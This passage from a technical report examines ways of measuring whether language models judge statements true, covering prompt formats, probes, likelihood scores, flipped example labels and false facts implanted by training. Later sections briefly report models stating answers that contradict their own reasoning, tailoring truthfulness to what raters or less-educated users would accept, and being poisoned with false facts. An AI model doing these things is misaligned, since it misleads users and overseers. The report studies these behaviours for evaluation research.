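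Tuning a prompt in only one language carries a similar risk. The system in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* chose the correct statement about an image 94.9 percent of the time in English and 90.4 percent in Arabic. The team attributes the gap mainly to having tested the prompt wording, label tokens and score weights only in English.

### Reporting a spread over formats

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of results over plausible formats. For few-shot TRUE/FALSE prompting, the following procedure would do this.

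1. Choose at least ten formats before looking at any results. Vary the cue, the separators, the line breaks and the capital letters, but keep the examples and their order fixed. The effect of order needs its own test.
2. For each format, check where the model gives its answer and which label forms are single tokens. Sum the probabilities of those forms, and record the label mass.
3. Run every format on the same test statements. Set a separate threshold for each format, using other statements of which half are true.
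4. Report the median, lowest and highest accuracy and AUROC, along with the number of formats.
5. Report the share of statements that receive the same verdict with every format.

The table shows invented results for five formats.

| Cue before the label | Label mass | Accuracy, threshold at 0 | Accuracy, corrected threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This statement is:" | 0.97 | 84% | 88% | 0.95 |
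| "Label:" | 0.95 | 71% | 87% | 0.94 |
| "LABEL -" | 0.96 | 79% | 86% | 0.94 |
| "True or false?" | 0.88 | 86% | 87% | 0.94 |
| None | 0.21 | 58% | 69% | 0.76 |

A report could state that median accuracy after correction was 87 percent and ranged from 69 to 88 percent across five formats. The other columns help to explain the range. The cue "Label:" caused a strong bias, which the corrected threshold removed. The model ranked the statements less accurately in the format without a cue, and the low label mass there suggests that it often predicted something other than a label. A researcher may exclude such formats only under a rule set in advance, such as a minimum label mass of 0.5.

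The number of formats belongs in the report because the spread in accuracy between them tends to grow as a researcher adds more. The spread also depends on the number of statements, since chance differences are larger on a small set. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make independent errors. The best would beat the worst by about 9 points on average on 200 statements, and by about 3 on 2,000. Resampling the statements many times and recalculating the spread each time shows how uncertain it is.

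The formats should also differ only in ways the researcher wants to study. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* uses five prompt variants per task, but one adds three solved examples and another, for reasoning tasks, asks the model to think step by step. The spread across these variants therefore reflects the examples and the step-by-step instruction as well as the layout.

Testing hundreds of formats in full can take a lot of compute. Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread algorithm uses half of its evaluations to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and it tests the formats that look most extreme on more items. With 320 formats and 2,500 test items, it estimated the spread between the best and worst formats to within 2 points using 5 percent of the evaluations a full test would need.

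A researcher comparing two models should run both on every format and report how often each one scores higher. If one model scores higher with six formats and the other with four, a test with a single format could have favoured either.

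## Prompted answers compared with probes and sentence likelihoods

Changing a prompt's layout can change whether a model labels a statement true or false, so researchers often want a second measure of the same judgement. They can use a probe, which reads the model's activations, or they can compare the statement's probability after an introduction that calls it true with its probability after one that calls it false. Neither method reads the answer from a label token, and the results of both sometimes differ from the prompted answer.

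Accuracy alone doesn't show which measure is closer to the model's judgement. If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a measure that captured this judgement correctly would label the statement TRUE and be marked wrong. A probe is also trained to match the researcher's labels, so it may rely on any information in the activations that predicts them, even information the model doesn't use in its answers.

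Average accuracy also doesn't show how often each measure is right when the two disagree. If a probe gets 900 of 1,000 statements right, a prompt gets 800 right, and they disagree on 200, the probe is right about 150 of those and the prompt about 50. A researcher who assumed that in every disagreement the model knew something that the prompt failed to elicit would be wrong a quarter of the time.

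### Statements that are true, false or neither

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) compared prompting with several kinds of probe on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The seven base models and nine chat models had about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each contains affirmative and negated statements, such as the negated "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia". Each also contains statements about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist in the world or in fiction. A model can't have learned anything about such a city, so these statements have the label "neither".

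Their prompt had no solved examples and offered six numbered options. They measured the probability the model gave each number as the next token. Option 1 counted as true, option 2 as false, and options 3 and 4 together as neither. The last two options were included to detect models that did not follow the instructions. One of these options described the statement as true, false and neither at once. If most of the probability fell outside the first four options, they counted the model as abstaining.

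The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 for random guessing. The table shows the published scores averaged over the 16 models.

| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | .44 | .29 | .13 |
| Mean-difference probe, last token | .68 | .55 | .41 |
| Mean-difference probe, all tokens | under .10 | under .10 | under .10 |
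| sAwMIL probe | .96 | .79 | .87 |

The mean-difference probe is the mass-mean probe from Marks and Tegmark. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed sAwMIL, which uses every token of a statement and combines separate classifiers for true, false and neither.

### Where common probes did worse than the prompt

The mean-difference probe beat the prompt when it read only the last token of the statement, but did much worse than the prompt when it read every token and the highest-scoring one determined the verdict. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included the every-token test because ordinary text doesn't mark where a factual claim ends. Unlike a prompt, a probe trained on last tokens needs that information. On unfinished statements, the mean-difference probe often gave confident verdicts before the model had read the word that made the claim true or false.

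Another common probe, TTPD, separates truth from whether a sentence contains "not". With all tokens, it averaged .09 on cities for the nine chat models, while the prompt averaged .55. For the seven base models, the probe averaged .54 and the prompt .30.

Some probes scored lower than the prompt even on the last token. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the prompt scored .82 on cities, while the three common probes scored between .71 and .78. This model had the best prompt scores on all three datasets, so the case for replacing its answers with one of these probes is weak.

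The all-token failures matter less to a researcher with a list of separate statements, who knows where each one ends. The "neither" statements are a more serious problem. The common probes had learned only to separate true from false, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a rule that returned "neither" when a probe's score was too uncertain. Even with this rule, the probes often labeled statements about invented things true or false with high confidence.

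The prompt contained no examples to show base models the format. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.00 on cities, which may reflect the format more than its knowledge of geography. Changing the options from "correct" and "incorrect" to "true" and "false", or shuffling their numbers, also changed some models' scores considerably.

The sAwMIL results are stronger evidence that activations contain information missing from the answers. Even when trained on one dataset and tested on another, sAwMIL averaged between .62 and .90. But the probe had labeled training examples of all three classes, including statements with invented names. Part of its advantage could come from detecting unfamiliar names, which isn't the same as judging truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that checking this requires more natural examples of missing knowledge.

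### What two labels do with an unknown statement

A TRUE/FALSE prompt can't record that a model is unable to assess a statement. Every statement gets a score, and if nothing in the statement itself makes either label more likely, the prompt's bias determines the result. If the bias adds 1.2 to every log-odds score, for example, a statement about an invented town would get a normalised score of 0.77, which looks like a fairly confident TRUE. With a bias of −1.2, the same statement would look like a fairly confident FALSE.

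Correcting the bias would move the score to 0.50, but that score is also ambiguous. A model could reach it because it has no information about the town, or because its training text contained equally strong evidence on both sides. Label mass doesn't distinguish these cases, since a model can put nearly all its probability on the two labels and still have no basis for choosing between them.

Comparing the statement's score with that of its negation is a better check. If both score 1.2, the model rates neither claim as more likely to be true, provided it handles "not" correctly in familiar statements.

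Offering a third answer helps only if the model uses it properly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad offered "neither", but many models still chose one answer far too often. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, overused "false". The experiment counts "false" as an error for statements about invented things, but some of those answers may be defensible, since a person might call "The city of Norvale is in Latvia" false on learning that no such city exists.

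The log-odds score also places every statement on a single line from FALSE to TRUE. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their probes' directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They should be opposites if unknown statements simply lay halfway between true and false ones, so the result suggests that unknown statements differ from both in some further way, which a single TRUE-versus-FALSE score can't capture. It is again unclear whether that difference concerns truth or only familiarity.

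### Whether a probe finds truth or something close to it

To answer a prompt, the model has to follow the format, connect its judgement to a label and overcome any preference for one word. Each step can add an error. The argument for trusting a probe is that it avoids these steps by reading the activations at the end of the statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) cites earlier work on disagreements between probes and answers, which found that probes were often better calibrated where the model's output was uncertain.

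The argument depends on the probe actually detecting what the model judges true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, using classifiers like those that had outperformed OPT-6.7B's near-chance answers. Classifiers trained on statements without "not" failed on negated versions of the same statements.

The failure shows how a probe can learn a correlate of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggested one such feature, whether a city belongs to a country. A probe for that feature would be right about every city statement without a negation, but would call "Paris is not in France" true.

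Training on both plain and negated statements removes this shortcut. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that truth directions carried over well to simple logical transformations of the statements, but less well to question-answering tasks. However, adding negated statements doesn't separate truth from common belief.

Prompted answers can have these problems too. A model can answer TRUE because a statement sounds familiar, and negated questions can mislead it, as they did Claude Opus 4.7. Failure on negation is a reason to distrust a measure, but it doesn't automatically make the other measure more trustworthy.

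### The layer changes the result for negated statements

Poulis and colleagues address the negation problem more specifically. They trained a linear probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, including the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one set of probes on plain city statements and then tested them on negated ones.

In the Llama model, these probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, where chance is 0.5. The probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one, as a detector of matching names would. In the middle layers, the same training method produced probes that handled both kinds of statement.

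Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations followed a direction that reverses under negation and how much followed one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent and the stable one about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers the stable direction explained more than the reversing one.

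A probe that fails on negation may have been trained on too early a layer, before the model has combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. Testing a single layer therefore isn't enough to conclude that a model has no usable representation of truth. The classifiers Levinstein and Herrmann tested might still have failed at a later layer, since the models and probes differ.

Harder statements remained difficult for probes even at a later layer. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these claims reached an AUROC of about 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The model may not have finished counting by the end of the statement, or it may store the result in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the prompted answer and the probe disagree about such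 a claim, the probe isn't clearly the more reliable of the two.

### Asking the question changes what the probe finds

Researchers usually train probes on bare statements and then compare them with answers to prompts that ask about truth. Poulis and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. One of their templates was:

```
Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?
The city of Paris is in France. Answer:
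```

In other prompts, the model was asked whether the statement was correct, or whether it could evaluate the statement's truthfulness. In each case, the probe's input was the activations at the last token of the prompt. For simple factual statements, the directions the probe found were almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements was also much less accurate when the model was asked whether the statement was correct.

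By contrast, probes trained with different questions learned similar directions, whether the answers were "True" and "False" or "Yes" and "No", so the probes weren't just detecting that the model was about to write a particular word.

The questions also helped some probes work on kinds of statement they weren't trained on. At layer 25 of the Llama model, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic worked poorly on bare factual statements. When both the training and test prompts included a question about truth, its average AUROC on factual statements was 0.96. Gemma models benefited on different combinations of tasks, and no question made the probes work reliably on counting.

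In one control prompt, Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", and the direction stayed close to the one from bare statements. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made little difference. Prompts that ended with "Answer:" but began with "Read the following sentence" or random words changed the direction less and did not bring the same improvement on new tasks. The effect therefore seems to need both a question about truth and a place to answer it.

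A likely explanation is that the model begins to form its answer at that position. This would fit the patching experiments in The Geometry of Truth, where activations at the end of the prompt already predicted a truth label. A probe there may pick up a judgement that the question led the model to make, along with some of the prompt's bias. Agreement between the probe and the prompted answer would then be weak confirmation, because the two measures are not independent. Poulis and colleagues did not test how closely their probes agree with the models' answers.

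### Scoring the statement instead of the label

A likelihood score avoids both probe training and label tokens. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, give the model an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and calculate the probability of the whole statement as the continuation. They repeat this with "factually false" and compare the results:

```
statement score = log P(statement | "true" introduction)
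                  − log P(statement | "false" introduction)
```

Srey and colleagues use an approach similar to the "It is true that" baseline that Azaria and Mitchell tried on OPT-6.7B, but they average the score over five pairs of introductions and convert it into a probability.

Bayes' rule relates this score to the usual label score. If TRUE and FALSE stand for the two labels and s for the statement, then:

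```
log [P(TRUE | s) / P(FALSE | s)]
    = log [P(s | TRUE) / P(s | FALSE)] + log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]
```

The left side is the log-odds score from a TRUE/FALSE prompt, and the first term on the right is the statement score. The last term is the prior log-odds, meaning how strongly the model favours TRUE before it is given the statement. It is the same for every statement, so it acts like a label bias.

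Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −18.0 after the "true" introduction and −19.2 after the "false" one. The statement score is the difference, 1.2, which with equal priors gives a 77 percent probability that the statement is true. If the model's prior probability for TRUE were twice that for FALSE, the label score would be 1.2 + 0.69 = 1.89, which gives a probability of 87 percent.

If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly across both prompts, its two scores would always differ by the same amount, so they would rank the statements identically and have the same AUROC. Real models don't have to follow the rule, because the prompts contain different text and training doesn't force their probabilities to agree. A researcher can check whether the difference is constant by subtracting one score from the other for each statement. If the result is 0.7 for one statement and −2 for another,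 a constant label bias can't explain the disagreement.

Rare words and other effects shared by both introductions largely cancel in the subtraction, and Srey and colleagues show that this can improve confidence calibration. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same average, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, and the prior is right, then:

```
calibration error ≤ σ × √(1 − ρ) / (2√2)
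```

This calibration error is a root-mean-square measure, not the binned one. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The formula gives only an upper limit and doesn't establish how strongly the errors correlate in practice. Effects that differ between the introductions don't cancel. For example, people tend to write "it is false that" before claims that someone might believe, so an absurd falsehood may be improbable after either introduction.

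### Results against P(True)

Srey and colleagues compared the two approaches on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, covering the same six topics as Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The P(True) prompt showed a statement with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and included no solved examples. The table uses the normalised version of P(True).

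| Models and prompt | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, statement score | Calibration error, P(True) | Calibration error, statement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | .782 | .736 | .182 | .140 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | .751 | .678 | .197 | .117 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | .550 | .652 | .239 | .088 |
| Average | .694 | .689 | .206 | .115 |

The average AUROCs are almost equal, but both methods' performance varied across the three settings. P(True) ranked statements better than the statement score did in plain text, the setting closest to few-shot TRUE/FALSE prompting. With a chat template, P(True) fell close to chance and the statement score was better.

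Low label mass probably explains part of that fall. With the chat template, P(True) had a Brier score of 0.497 without normalisation and 0.320 with it. Giving every statement a probability of 0 would score about 0.5, since about half the statements are true. Such a large gap between the two versions is possible only if the two labels often held little of the probability, which suggests that many models would have begun their answers with something else. Reading the answer at a better position might have narrowed the difference between the methods.

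The statement score's lower calibration error also calls for some caution, because probabilities near 50 percent keep this error low on a balanced dataset. Srey and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens so that long statements don't get extreme values, which moves the probabilities closer to 50 percent. For an eight-token statement, this reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.15 and the probability from 77 to 54 percent. The method's average Brier score was 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

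The effect was clearest in Hindi and Thai, where the statement score had a calibration error of only about 0.06 but an AUROC of 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. The score was most informative in English, where its AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.744 for normalised P(True), even though its calibration error was higher, at 0.158.

Even in English, part of the signal could come from how likely the text is. The probability of a statement, with no introduction calling it true or false, had an AUROC of 0.725. Comparing introductions gave a higher AUROC, but negated statements would be a harder test because the true statement is often the less likely text.

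Converting the score into a probability also requires an assumption about what share of the statements are true. Srey and colleagues assumed that half were. When they varied the share of false statements between 10 and 90 percent, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Supplying the correct share lowered the error to as little as 0.04 without changing the ranking of statements. A statement score avoids the bias of the label tokens, but it requires the same information about the test set as many bias corrections do.

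## Wrong labels in the examples: copying versus judging

A statement's score also depends on the labels the prompt gives to the example statements. The examples can teach a model the answer format (one of two labels after the cue), the task (judging whether a statement is true) and a rule for assigning labels (TRUE goes with true statements). Correct labels teach all three at once, so researchers have used wrong labels to separate them, mostly on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

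### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

Other changes lowered scores more. In most setups, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly, as in a TRUE/FALSE prompt. Showing the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the kind of text, the possible labels and the format, and that the model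 learns the link between texts and labels in earlier training.

If the same holds for TRUE/FALSE prompts, the answers depend mostly on what the model learned in training. But random labels are a mild test. With two labels, about half of the examples stay correct, and the wrong ones follow no other rule. Some models also had little accuracy to lose, since GPT-J was barely above chance on many datasets when it predicted labels directly. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

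The format of the examples can also override the task. In Liu's test with dog and cat descriptions, some prompts used a mix of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models gave those five words 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that some attention heads collect the set of labels from the examples, while others match the test item to one of them.

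### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts the labels' usual meanings. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) swapped the two labels in the examples but scored the answers by the correct labels. A model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would score close to 0.

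Each prompt had 16 examples per label. With every label flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. The accuracy of small models changed little, and that of the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. This helps explain why Min and colleagues, who tested no model stronger than the largest GPT-3, saw little effect from wrong labels.

Google's PaLM models fell to accuracies as low as 31 percent, but their instruction-tuned versions never dropped clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning makes models rely more on the labels' usual meanings. But it doesn't always prevent flipping, since text-davinci-002 flipped its answers despite being trained to follow instructions.

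Newer models show that size isn't the only factor. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labeled examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 percent of film reviews correctly. With eight examples with flipped labels, it got 47.4 percent right, which is close to chance and far from a full reversal.

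Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a prompt, but eight examples may be too few to show this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned flipped sentiment labels, though it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than 1 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

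The conflict is easier to see in a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave 32 labeled film reviews and no instructions to DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on 100 more reviews.

| Examples with the wrong label | Accuracy | Average reasoning length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

The reasoning was longest when most labels were wrong but a few were right, so neither the usual rule nor its reverse fitted every example. In one such case, DeepSeek-R1 considered and rejected the idea that the labels were reversed, then settled on a rule based on whether a review had an even number of e's.

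The same study also gave DeepSeek-R1 false passages, including one that placed Oslo on the Arctic Circle. The model wrote in its reasoning that Oslo is far south of it, but continued, "I have to go with what's written there", and answered "Oslo". The answer alone would have suggested that the model had accepted the claim.

### A flipped TRUE/FALSE prompt

This is the prompt from the start of the report with every label reversed:

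```
The violin is a wind instrument. This statement is: TRUE
The Danube flows into the Black Sea. This statement is: FALSE
Copper conducts electricity. This statement is: FALSE
Mercury is larger than Jupiter. This statement is: TRUE
The Atacama Desert is in Chile. This statement is:
```

A model that follows the examples should answer FALSE because it judges the statement true. A simple formula shows how this affects the log-odds score, L:

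```
L = r × t + b
```

Here t is the model's judgement of the statement, positive for true and negative for false, and b is the label bias. The number r is 1 if the model applies the usual rule, −1 if it applies the reversed rule and 0 if the two cancel out. In the next table, t is 2 for the Chile statement and −2 for the same statement with "Kenya", and b is 0.5.

| Rule applied | r | Score, Chile | Score, Kenya | AUROC for this pair |
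|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The judgement, t, is the same in every row. In the last row, both verdicts are wrong, but the scores separate the statements as well as they do in the first. An accuracy of 6 percent, like DeepSeek-R1's, therefore carries about as much information as 94 percent. The middle row looks like ignorance, although the model can tell the statements apart. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 47.4 percent could reflect such a mixture, since the model clearly could classify the reviews.

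If the model fully follows both prompts, a researcher can separate t from b as with a statement and its negation. For the Chile statement, t is (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2 and b is (2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the bias is the same in both prompts. Flipping the labels also changes the last label from FALSE to TRUE, which could change the bias, so a researcher should average over several orders of the examples.

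In a few-shot prompt, the answer TRUE means roughly "this statement belongs with the ones labeled TRUE". It shows that the model judges the statement true only if the model has inferred that being true is what those examples have in common. Correctly labeled examples and the ordinary meaning of "true" make this likely, but a high P(TRUE) alone doesn't establish it.

A flipped prompt could also test interventions like Marks and Tegmark's. If adding a vector to the activations makes a statement seem true to the model, it should raise P(TRUE) when the example labels are correct and lower it when they are flipped. A vector that only promotes the word "TRUE" would raise P(TRUE) in both cases.

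### Earlier layers and false examples

The formula assumes that flipped labels do not change the model's judgement. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for evidence of this inside 11 models by converting the activations after each layer directly into predictions. They used 14 text-classification datasets and up to 40 examples per prompt.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. In later layers, it rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table compares the average accuracy, in percent, of the full models and of versions whose later layers Halawi and colleagues had switched off.

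| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, later layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, later layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J improved much. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gain for GPT-NeoX could be due to chance. Even in GPT-J, the gap between correct and false examples shrank only from 28 to 16 points, so the false labels still affected the answers from the early layers.

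Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total, closed 38.9 percent of the gap on average, while removing five random heads had little effect. The heads copy selectively. In a toy task where the prompt labeled vegetables "sport", they attended from "beet" to the labels of other vegetables. To copy the right false label, the model first has to classify the item, so copying a label and judging an item are not strict alternatives.

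When the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", early-layer predictions for film reviews were no better than chance. This is consistent with early layers using the ordinary meanings of the label words and later layers applying the rule in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues suspected that a model given false examples encodes the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. Their results support this more for GPT-J than for the other two models in the table.

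### Answers changed by training

False examples affect a model only while they are in the prompt, but training on false text changes the model itself. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible false one, such as "puck" and "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The score was:

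```
log P(correct answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)
```

This measure is like the log-odds score, but it compares two answers to a question instead of the labels TRUE and FALSE. When 10 percent of the training texts gave the false answer, the models preferred that answer in 5 to 9 percent of cases. The rate was 27 to 33 percent when half of the texts did and over 55 percent when at least 90 percent did. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the range from 50 to 100 percent, which doesn't match the result at 50 percent. Ambiguous responses did not become more common, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

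Churina and colleagues define a belief as a preference between two answers, and by that definition the models' beliefs changed. But the training rewarded the models for predicting "ball" in texts about hockey, and they could learn to do this without changing any other judgement about the sport. One training text is about street hockey, which players can play with a ball.

Their further tests give mixed evidence. Early in training, the models produced coherent justifications for false answers, such as that helium has four protons. Later, the models still gave false answers, but the justifications broke down into repetition and scores on a commonsense benchmark fell sharply, so general damage to the models may explain part of the change. Correct answers also became rarer when the researchers asked in Russian, but the responses were more often ambiguous than in English. If the models had simply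 come to judge that hockey players hit a ball, the language of the question should have mattered less.

Copying activations from an undamaged model into the retrained one restored up to 56.8 percent of the correct preferences. The copied activations may have carried the answers, so this doesn't show that the retrained model still had the facts.

### Testing how deeply a model holds a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out three tests for an implanted fact: whether the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and has activations that resemble those for facts it learned normally. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one condition, they stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, and in another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as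 true.

Both methods passed the first test for most facts. For example, the models used the false oven temperature when they wrote software for a smart oven, and it affected their estimates of bakeries' maintenance budgets. But when Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact, the prompted models' answers often stopped reflecting it. The trained models' answers mostly still did, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

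Even a model that had learned a false law of gravity through training was inconsistent about it. The model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A TRUE/FALSE prompt would have returned a single score for the law, which would not have shown that the model's answer depended on the task.

Evidence from the model's internals was also inconclusive. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true whether they came from a prompt or from training, even though the model abandoned the prompted ones when challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may measure coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

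Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also check whether the model says where it got the fact. Before training, Qwen3-8B often went along with a false fact in its prompt but almost always named the prompt as the source. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt. After they trained the model on documents about 10,000 other facts, the share of responses showing belief rose from 0.09 to 0.86 on simple questions about new facts. A one-token answer has no room for a source, so a TRUE/FALSE score could be the same before and after such training.

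If training shifts the score of "Cakes usually bake at 450°F" towards TRUE, a researcher can run similar checks with more statements to see whether the model's judgement has changed. If it has, the score of "A cake needs a cooler oven than a pizza at 400°F" should fall, and a Spanish translation of the original claim should also shift towards TRUE. The shift should remain after a warning that some of the training text was false, and when the labels in the examples are flipped, the original claim should shift towards FALSE. If only the score of the trained sentence changes, the training has probably changed the model's answer to that sentence more than its judgement.

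### What seems true to the evaluator

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded their model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its belief scores, but they warn that the scores became harder to trust because the training targeted the behaviour that the scores measure.

The same concern applies to training on human ratings. Raters can reward only what looks true to them, so a model may learn to give answers raters would accept. Marks and Tegmark wanted to find out what a model believes because its outputs can be unreliable in this way. They cite an experiment in which AI assistants gave more false answers after reading that the user had little education.

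Base models haven't had this training, but a few-shot prompt can raise a similar problem. The statements about violins and copper fit the rules "TRUE means true" and "TRUE means whatever the list's author believes" equally well.

On simple, uncontroversial statements, the two rules will rarely give different answers. Nearly every evaluator knows that copper conducts electricity, so a model gains nothing by answering FALSE. TRUE is therefore a reasonable sign of the model's own judgement on such statements, but the statements can't be used to tell which rule the model follows. Marks and Tegmark accept this limit for their own data.

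Testing the difference requires statements on which the evaluator is wrong and the model probably isn't. A researcher could add popular misconceptions to the examples, all labeled TRUE, and keep the other labels correct. If the model then answered TRUE to new misconceptions but still rejected ordinary falsehoods, it would be predicting the beliefs of the list's author. Testing the same new misconceptions with only correct labels in the prompt would show whether the model does this by default, provided that other evidence showed it had the right facts.
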